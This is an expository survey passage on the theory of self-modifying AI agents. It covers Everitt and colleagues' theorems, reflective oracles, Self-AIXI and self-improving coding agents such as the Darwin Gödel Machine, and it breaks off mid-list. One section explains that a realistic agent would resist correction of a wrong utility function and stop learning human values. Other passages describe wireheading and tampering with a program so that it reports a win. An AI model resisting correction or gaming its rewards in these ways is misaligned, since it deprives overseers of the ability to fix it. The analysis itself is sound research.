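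Suppose the workshop machine gets a utility of 0.5 for each day it works and 0 for each day it idles, with γ = 0.9. If it works every day, the total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The machine can keep its utility function or install one that always gives 1, and it will work today either way. A successor with the new function has no reason to work, so suppose it idles.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing the new one |
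|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic machine installs the new function because it will count every later day as worth 1. The ignorant machine is indifferent because it expects to keep working either way. Only the realistic machine foresees that it will do just one day's work if it installs the function. The machine in case 2 reasoned like the realistic machine when it refused the successor that collects scrap metal.

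### A theorem for each agent

Everitt and colleagues prove that, after any history, an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent is to always install the utility function that assigns 1 to everything. This policy has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Having the agent correctly predict its successor's choices does not help, because the successor will still value everything at 1. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its "deluded rewards".

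For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one self-modification provably have the same value. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore make any modification or none, and might install a program that damages its own circuits. Designers could easily build such an agent by accident, since the usual model of an agent and its environment does not allow actions to affect the agent itself.

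The realistic agent is the safe one. Suppose the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function. Let πₜ be the policy that is running at step t, after any number of self-modifications. For every history h that the agent can reach,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action, calculated with the first utility function. Whatever policy is running, its choice is as good as the one the first policy would have made.

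The proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose the present policy chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor is strictly worse than keeping the present policy. If the workshop machine's successor would idle forever after a percept with probability 0.001, installing it lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045. An exact maximiser rejects even a loss this small. Any successor it installs therefore chooses optimally too, and the same argument applies to that successor's own successor.

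This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignorant agents also have such a policy. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to calculate the same choices faster.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the equality holds only with probability one, because an agent loses nothing by installing a successor that would act badly after a percept the agent considers impossible. The objection matters only for models that allow percepts with probability zero. Everitt and colleagues define a belief in a way that rules out such percepts.

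The theorem formalises the argument about Gandhi's pill, which Yudkowsky said in 2011 he could not make formal. It does not assume a last day, and it covers changes to the whole policy, including the part that chooses successors. The chess agent, if realistic, will not set its utility to 1, because its successor would be worse at winning. But it might still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports a win, since this changes the percepts and not the utility function.

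A realistic agent can also preserve things its designers would rather change. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will try to become an agent that does not learn. If they made it explore at random, it may remove the exploration, because exploring at random usually lowers expected utility.

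### What discounting does

The standard theorem behind p* requires discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a utility between 0 and 1 each day, everything after day 50 can add at most 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.05, to a total that could be as high as 10. The first 50 days therefore almost determine which policies are good, and looking further ahead can make the remaining uncertainty arbitrarily small.

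Without discounting, there may be no best policy to name. Suppose the machine can press a button once, and pressing it on day n has a utility of 1 − 1/n. Waiting another day before pressing is always better, but never pressing gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of pressing on day n is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/n), which is 0.54 on day 3, 0.547 on day 4 and 0.525 on day 5, so the best policy is to press on day 4.

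Discounting also gives endless self-modification a value of 0, as the risk of a breakdown did in case 3.

The discount rate must also be constant. Otherwise the machine might choose to replace its evaluator for the same reason that the planner with the bond wanted a trustee.

### What the model takes as given

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the first policy is already optimal. Everitt and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value function is defined as expected performance measured by the original utility function. The theorem adds that later policies will be as good, but it gives no method for finding the first one.

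The values also come from the theorist, not from a calculation by the agent. In case 4, the machine could make a part and stop, or install q, the program it was running. Suppose each installation takes a day and γ = 0.9. In the policy model, q is a name, and the theorist looks up ι(q). Installing q is worth 0.9 if ι(q) makes a part, and 0 if ι(q) installs q again. Making the part now is worth 1, so it is better in both cases. The evaluation does not loop, because the theorist settled what q does before comparing the options.

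But the pseudocode for q never returns a choice, so running it does not yield a policy, and an interpreter could not give ι a value for q. The theorist could add a convention that a program counts as idling if it never returns a choice. Then ι would be well defined, but no computer could calculate it for every program, because working out which programs never return a choice would require a halting oracle.

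So expected utility theory can represent the replacement of an evaluator, at least for an ideal agent with discounted utilities. Yudkowsky's 2006 remark is too strong if it is about what the theory can represent. It still stands if it is about an agent that has to compute what its successor will do, because the policy model assumes that this computation is already done.

Fallenstein and Soares tried to give the agent itself a way to reason about its successors in a model similar to Orseau and Ring's, and ran into the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. In the later paper *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposed agents that learn models of their own calculations of future values. He aimed to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

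The ideal agent can safely have the power to modify itself. But computation also takes no time in the policy model, so the agent would gain nothing from a faster evaluator. The same is true of the agents in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's proofs.

Finally, the agent knows in advance which of its actions will change its policy and what the new policy will be. Everitt and colleagues think it should have to learn this. Their examples include a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by hitting a rock. Tětek and colleagues note that self-modification may not even be possible to define for an agent that is part of the physical world, because no clear boundary separates the agent from its environment.

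### Agents that almost maximise

A real machine would sometimes pick an option slightly worse than the best one. Tětek and colleagues kept the policy model but replaced the perfect maximiser with an "ε-optimiser", whose choice is worth at most ε (the Greek letter epsilon) less than the best available. They proved that after self-modification, the expected loss of future value at step t can be as large as

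min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most any agent can lose, so it only caps the first. The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at step 1. The agent tolerates losses of up to ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t.

To show that the bound is almost exact, they describe a series of policies, each of which installs the next. The early ones work and the later ones idle. Suppose working is worth 1 a day, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. A machine that works for 66 days and then idles forever loses 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, as valued on day 1. That is within the allowed error, so an ε-optimiser may choose this plan. The table shows the loss of future value as measured on later days.

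| Day | Largest possible expected loss | Loss for the machine that idles from day 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

An unmodified machine that re-evaluated its options daily and always chose one within 0.01 of the best would not idle on day 67, because by then it would lose 10 by idling. The self-modifying machine may no longer have an evaluator that could detect this loss. Nesov worried about small errors accumulating over many rewrites, but here the first choice of successor alone can cause the whole loss.

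The bound is also an average over percepts, so an unlucky machine may lose everything much sooner. Suppose a working machine gets a utility of 1 a day. Choosing the successor that idles forever after a percept of probability 0.001 then lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009. An exact maximiser would reject that successor, but a machine with ε = 0.01 might accept it, and would never work again if the percept occurred on the first day.

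Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With ε still at 0.01, the possible loss reaches its maximum by day 9 if γ = 0.5, by day 67 if γ = 0.9 and by day 918 if γ = 0.99. This is a serious problem for designers who care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable. It would not trouble someone who really cares less about later days, because the whole loss, discounted to day 1, is at most 0.01.

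Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. If an agent maximises exactly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, then with γ = 0.9 its loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. Both limits are far above the 0.01 that the ε-optimiser loses at first, but they do not grow, because an exact maximiser installs only successors that are just as good by its own beliefs and utilities. Self-modification therefore does not make its original mistake worse.

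These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline in this way. Their model limits the size of each error but does not specify how likely errors are, and a model with random errors might give a different result. They also considered telling the agent how imprecise its choices are, but in their model this would not necessarily help, because its reasoning about that imprecision would be subject to the same error.

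## Reflective oracles and agents inside their own hypotheses, from 2015

The policy model of Everitt and colleagues requires knowing in advance what every program does. No predictor that always gives definite answers can correctly predict every program that consults it, because a program could ask the predictor what it will do and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random.

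The game Matching Pennies illustrates the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's source code, and each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes. If each could predict the other, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would avoid the first's, so no pair of definite choices is consistent. The economist Ken Binmore had already observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

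### What the oracle must answer

The programs in this theory can toss coins and consult an oracle, O. A query to O consists of the text of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The query means "is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?", and O has to follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, O returns 1.
- If the probability is less than p, O returns 0.
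- If the probability equals p, O may return either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

M may consult O, so the probability in these rules depends on O's answers. O is reflective if it satisfies the rules for every query. *Embedded Agency* contrasts reflective oracles with the infinite hierarchy of ever stronger oracles, because a reflective oracle can answer queries about programs that use it.

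A program can measure a probability by querying O repeatedly. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. For the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, O returns 0, 1, 0 and 0 respectively. These answers place the probability between 0.25 and 0.3125, and further queries narrow the range.

Some programs may never output anything. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may answer as if the probability of 1 were any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, in any proportion.

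### The diagonal program in numbers

The diagonal program D queries O about whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. D outputs 0 if O returns 1, and outputs 1 if O returns 0. If O returns 1 with probability q, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The table shows what the rules require q to be, given the value that O actually uses.

| q | Probability that D outputs 1 | Value of q that the rules require |
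|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only q = 0.5 is consistent. D still does the opposite of every answer it receives, but O's prediction is not false, because D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and the rules allow either answer at that threshold. As in Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus, the fixed point is a probability rather than an act.

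### Why such an oracle exists

This solves the problem for one program, but a reflective oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists using two infinite tables, one listing the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each query and the other listing the probability that each program outputs 1.

They then define a way to revise both tables:

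1. If the second table gives a program a probability above p, the revised first table must have 1 for the query about that program and p. If the probability is below p, it must have 0. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. The revised second table follows each program for one step. If the program tosses a fair coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two ways it could continue. If it consults the oracle, the new entry is again an average, weighted by the probabilities in the first table.

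A pair of tables is a fixed point if it is one of its own permitted revisions. The first table then describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a fixed point exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which applies to rules that permit a range of results, provided that each range is unbroken and that the permitted results don't jump as the tables change.

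The diagonal program shows why the proof needs random answers. On a graph of the required q against the actual q, the curve stays at 1 until the actual q reaches 0.5, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal line where the two values are equal crosses the curve on its vertical part. If O had to return definite answers, the vertical part would be missing, and the diagonal line would pass through the gap without meeting the curve.

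John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Many games have one only if players can use mixed strategies, in which they choose acts at random. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if agents of the kind described below play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows the rules for the queries they make. They also show that, for suitable finite sets of queries, one can construct a game whose equilibria yield an oracle that follows the rules for those queries.

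### An expected utility maximiser that makes one query

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent chooses between act 0 and act 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Its world is a program that may contain other agents, and may contain further copies of the agent itself. If U(0) and U(1) are the expected utilities of the two acts, we can write a comparison program E that outputs 1 with probability

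(U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent sends O the query (E, 1/2) and performs whichever act O returns. If act 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and act 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so O returns 0. An agent with more than two acts can compare them in pairs and keep the better one each time.

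The pseudocode in case 4 evaluated a successor by running it. This agent never runs E, so it halts after one oracle query even if E's text describes a world that contains the agent. The text can refer to itself by Kleene's recursion theorem.

Suppose the workshop machine runs such a program. It can make a part worth 1 now, or install a copy of its program, which also cleans the tools. A part made by the copy is worth 1.25, but a second installation would wear out the machine before it made anything. The program cannot determine whether it is the original or the copy, so both install with the same probability r. Installing is therefore worth 1.25 × (1 − r) to the original.

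If r were 0, installing would be worth 1.25, so the rules would require the program to install. If r were 1, installing would be worth 0, so the program would have to make the part. The two acts are equally good only if 1.25 × (1 − r) = 1, which gives r = 0.2. The oracle therefore has to answer at random, and the program installs one time in five.

The oracle's answer is consistent, but it is not the best policy for the machine. Averaged over both choices, the output is (1 − r) + 1.25 × r × (1 − r). This is 1 when r = 0.2 and 1.0125 when r = 0.1, so designers who could fix r in advance would choose 0.1. The agent does not reach 0.1 because it treats the copy's choice as fixed when it evaluates its own. Dai's agent instead supposes an output for every run of its program at once.

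### The grain of truth problem

AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain a second AIXI. Economists had studied a general version of this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the others' strategies and always plays a best response to those beliefs as they are updated. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

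It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One class contains all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, a best response has the same form. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains every best response. A player that works out the best response usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it reasons about.

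Leike and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. This class includes every computable policy. It also includes the best responses, because finding one only requires comparing the expected utilities of acts, which a program can do by giving the oracle queries like (E, 1/2).

The oracle is essential when acts are tied. A program that calculates two values more and more precisely can find the larger one if they differ, but it will never finish if they are equal. A reflective oracle may return either answer in a tie, so the program always gets one.

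An expected utility maximiser can therefore belong to the class of environments it considers, and so can a successor that uses the same method. This is consistent with the economists' earlier impossibility results. John Nachbar had proved that, in certain repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that picks only acts the randising one might pick. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the reflective class breaks this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do, so no deterministic strategy on the list can always agree with it.

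An agent can have the truth among its hypotheses and still not learn to act well. If a Bayesian agent believes that an act might cause a permanent loss, it may avoid that act forever and never find out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, does what would be best in that environment for a while, and then picks again. They prove that the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best response approaches one, even when the agents do not know the game. Wyeth and colleagues later proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which ordinary Bayesian players play a known repeated game. They wrote that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved such a solution.

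### Limit computability

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but does not provide a way to find one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit computable. A function f is limit computable if there is an ordinary program φ such that

φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as k increases.

We can stop the program at any k and use its current answer, which will be close to the right one if k is large enough. But we may never know whether it is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever halt by running it for k steps and answering "yes" if it has halted and "no" if it hasn't. As k grows, the guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but we can't tell whether a "no" is final.

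To approximate a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues list all possible queries. At stage k, they consider answering the first k queries with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so at stage 3 the choices are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. An ordinary computer can run the programs in those queries for k steps and check whether the answers already break a rule. The search extends each acceptable set of answers to the next stage and backtracks when no extension is acceptable. In the limit, the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

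A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about what programs output. If programs could use every reflective oracle to solve the halting problem reliably, they could calculate the answers of the limit-computable reflective oracle to any required precision, instead of just querying it. A diagonal program could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite without any randomness, which would bring back the contradiction. The random answers at the threshold remove enough information to prevent this.

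Wyeth and Hutter note that the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles therefore has a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer. No one has shown as good a computability result for the original AIXI. But limit computability puts no bound on the wait for the final answer, so the result does not make the agent practical.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own later choices instead of assuming that they will be the best ones. It maintains two sets of hypotheses, about its environment and about its own policy, and updates both as it observes what happens and what it does. To evaluate an act a, it calculates

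Q(a) is the expected total discounted reward from now on if the agent takes action a now and later acts as it predicts it will.

Self-AIXI then takes the act with the highest Q. It maximises only over the present act. For later steps, its formula averages over the acts it might take, whereas AIXI's takes a maximum. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which also takes into account what its successor will actually do, but Self-AIXI has to learn what it will do from its own behaviour.

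The idea for Self-AIXI came from game-playing programs that run a long search through possible moves and then train a model to imitate the results, so that later searches can be shorter. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with a model of its own behaviour.

Catt and colleagues give results suggesting that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. They assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself, but give no example in which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle. A program with the oracle can compute the self-predictions, compare the values of Q and choose an act, so the resulting policy belongs to the class that the agent considers. The argument still needs a condition on what the agent would expect after acts it does not normally take, and no one has shown that this condition holds for any choice of the two classes.

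Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, thinks this condition practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent predicts that it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it plans both steps together and assumes it will choose to swim once it is in the water.

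Demski, Hsia and Rapoport had to assume that their agents never underestimate their own later choices, but the swimmer does underestimate them. The reflective oracle lets the swimmer's hypotheses include its true policy, but does not make the swimmer give that policy a high enough probability for it to jump.

### Predicting a universe that contains the predictor

Self-AIXI keeps its predictions of itself separate from its predictions of the environment, so its own acts give it no evidence about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by a group mainly at Google, removes this separation. In it, each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's acts and its observations, so an agent that sees itself cooperate may expect similar agents to cooperate.

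In the game that Soares and Fallenstein's copied agents played, both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability c, its expected payoff is 2c for cooperating and c + 3(1 − c), or 3 − 2c, for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better if c is above 0.75, whereas a causal decision theorist would always defect.

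The agent initially assigns higher probability to universes with such similarities, because they have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000 bits, but an agent and its copy take little more than 1,000. The group proves that, if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts correlate with other agents' acts. It then uses reflective oracles to construct agents whose hypotheses include both the true universe and all computable universes.

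Wyeth argues that the choice between separate and joint predictions matters less than it may appear. When the hypotheses are all the processes computable with a reflective oracle, each kind of prediction gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and an agent with joint predictions can learn that they are not, although the two agents start with different beliefs.

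Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, examines the predictor without an agent that makes choices. With a reflective oracle, a predictor can belong to the same class as its hypotheses, unlike the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. Programs can then use its forecasts to define further hypotheses.

Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns rules that cover only part of its data. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter pointed out that an ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the rule for even bits. Kusum constructs a hybrid hypothesis that uses the rule for even bits and the predictor's own forecasts for odd bits. Because this hybrid belongs to the class, the predictor must give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the hybrid's probability for it. If the rule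 takes 100 bits to describe, the fraction is about 2^(−100), apart from a constant factor. The predictor and the hybrid give the same forecasts for odd bits, so the predictor can give the correct value of an even bit a probability below 1/2 only about 100 times.

The result also covers rules that give a range of probabilities, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The odd bits could be an agent's actions and the even bits the environment's replies, so the agent could learn how the environment responds even if its own actions were hard to predict.

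The same bound explains how the predictor handles the earlier 1,000-bit program, which always outputs the bit the predictor gives the lower probability. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the predictor gives the program's next bit a probability below 1/2. The bound allows this only about 1,000 times on average. At every other step, the forecast must be exactly 1/2, which is also how the oracle handled D.

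### When the environment corrupts the agent

These models represent an agent that is uncertain about what it will do, so they might also represent one whose program goes wrong. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth considers a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms and would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

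Wyeth's alternative, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions and observations together, and plans only its present action. Suppose that for a cleaning robot, cleaning a room properly is worth 10, misbehaving in it is worth −20 and staying outside is worth 0. If the robot has learned that it misbehaves in 60 per cent of its visits, entering is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so it stays outside. AIXI would still value entering at 10, because it assumes that it will clean properly once inside.

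Wyeth models the corruption as a function f that takes the history and the act the agent has selected, and returns the act that occurs. If the environment, the agent's policy and f are computable with the oracle, the agent's hypotheses include the true situation. If f also leaves every act at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of the value of its acts approach the true values, which take later corruption into account.

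The agent handles corruption of its current act less well. If f always swaps two acts and the agent wants the first, it selects the first and gets the second. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter handles this case by working out what happened to each of its past acts. Wyeth considers the new agent's behaviour reasonable, arguing that a decision theory should identify which act an agent wants if it is in control.

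The function f changes what the agent does but not its program. Because f can depend on the whole history, it can still imitate a permanent replacement. After an upgrade, f could replace the agent's chosen actions with those the new program would choose. The old agent could learn to expect such replacements and judge their results by its own rewards. The model covers only replacements whose actions are computable with the same oracle.

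Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent would do almost as well as one that plans every step, provided it was nearly certain that it would keep following its own rule. He later marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent would not make the swimmer's mistake of underestimating what it could achieve after acts it does not normally take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

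### What selects the oracle

Many oracles can satisfy the rules, and they can make the same program behave differently. Recall the agent that gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for one of each. Suppose it chooses each press with a separate query. Three oracles are consistent:

| Probability of green at each press | Average payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 |
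| 0 | $5 |
| 1/3 | $3.33 |

In the last case, the oracle may randomise because pressing green is worth 10 × 1/3 and pressing red is worth the same amount, 5 × 2/3. Each of the three cases is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it. Their theory does not single out the equilibrium that pays $10. The program that did whatever was predicted had the same problem, since both predictions were correct.

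The choice of oracle also matters for programs that never halt. In case 4, the machine can make a part worth 1 or install q, the program it is already running. Installing q takes no time. Let r be the probability that q installs a copy when it uses the oracle. If r is less than 1, some copy will eventually make the part, so both acts are worth 1 and the oracle may give any answer. If r is 1, the comparison program simulates an endless series of installations and never outputs anything, so the oracle may again give any answer. Every r from 0 to 1 is therefore consistent, including r = 1, where no part is ever made. The proof that these agents choose a best act does not cover r = 1, because it assumes that the world program halts.

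The result changes if each installation has a 0.1 chance of breaking the machine. Installing is then worth at most 0.9, so the oracle must answer "make a part" and r must be 0. The agent gets this answer from a single query, whereas the pseudocode would call itself endlessly and never reach it. But the reflective oracle gives a definite answer here only because the equation x = 0.9 × max(1, x) already had a single solution. For the earlier equation, x = max(1, x), the choice is left to whoever picks the oracle.

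A designer could look for an oracle that picks good equilibria. Wyeth suggests a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle for agents that meet copies of themselves, but has not studied one. All the agents also have to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players but sensible for one agent that predicts itself and its environment.

A machine that rewrites itself falls between these two cases. Its successor is a separate program, but the machine can arrange for it to consult the same oracle. It can also install a program that ignores the oracle or uses it badly, and the oracle will answer queries about that program too. The machine cannot change the oracle, because the definition fixes the oracle's answers for all programs together, and the programs have instructions for consulting it but none for altering it. In the agent that Fallenstein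 and colleagues built, the oracle compares expected utilities, and the agent's own code only sends the query and carries out the reply. An upgrade therefore cannot change how the oracle makes that comparison, which is the part of the evaluator most important for the machine to examine beforehand.

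## Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure, from the 1980s to 2026

Programs that edit their own editing code have existed since the early 1980s, unlike reflective oracles, which no one can build. These programs create a successor, try it out without first working out its value, and then keep it or return to an earlier version.

### EURISKO and the success-story algorithm

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts by modifying small pieces of code. According to LessWrong, it used hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written by hand. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a later program that could also learn new heuristics.

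EURISKO stored each concept as a set of labelled slots. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of an energy gun in the game Traveller, with slots for weapon type and firing range. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that EURISKO also treated its heuristics as editable objects, so it could generate, change and test them. It did well at Traveller, and Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it produced some new designs and design rules for microelectronic devices.

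EURISKO could edit its heuristics, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove heuristics that led nowhere. Ren and colleagues take this criticism from a 1987 work by Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote their survey.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues automated that part with the success-story algorithm. It works on a policy that can modify itself, including the way it makes later modifications. The algorithm records each change and undoes those that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

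Suppose the workshop machine makes 1 part a day for ten days. It then makes change A and averages 1.5 parts a day for ten days, then makes change B and averages 1.2 for another ten. Its average is 37/30, or about 1.23, since the start, 27/20 = 1.35 since A, and 12/10 = 1.2 since B. The machine keeps a change only if its average since that change is higher than its average since the previous one, or since the start for the first change. It keeps A because 1.35 is more than 1.23. It goes back to the code it had before B because 1.2 is less than 1.35.

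The average since A includes the ten days after B, so if A had made the policy worse at choosing later changes, the average would eventually fall and the machine would undo A as well. A Gödel machine has to account for such effects in a proof before it makes a change, whereas the success-story algorithm measures them afterwards. The algorithm can also attribute a fall in the average to the wrong cause, since a spell of humid weather after B would lower it just as a bad change would.

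### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces several recent systems back to the Gödel machine, and notes that no feasible version existed until programmers could use large language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They argue that most changes to such a system can't be proved beneficial in practice. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

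Their system starts with one agent, a Python program that calls a language model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
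2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. In one of the two experiments, the strongest agents faced 200 tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

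After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Changes made during the rounds let the best agent view files by line and make several attempts at a task, with another model choosing between them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent 59.5 per cent, so the benefit of the new code was not limited to the original model.

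Part of the measured gain may come from choosing the agent with the highest score. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. Easier tasks do not explain the gap, because the first agent scored 14.0 per cent on the 50 tasks and 14.2 per cent on the full set.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the edits. It improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive avoids this problem. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

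### Hyperagents

An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that getting better at writing poetry would not have this effect. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into an instruction for the next edit. One could add a program to improve that procedure, but improving the added program would require another, and so on indefinitely.

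The solution is to combine a task agent and a meta agent in one program, called a hyperagent. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent is instructed only to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can also see earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The archive works as before.

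Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- **Coding:** the Polyglot tasks.
- **Paper review:** predicting whether a conference accepted an AI research paper.
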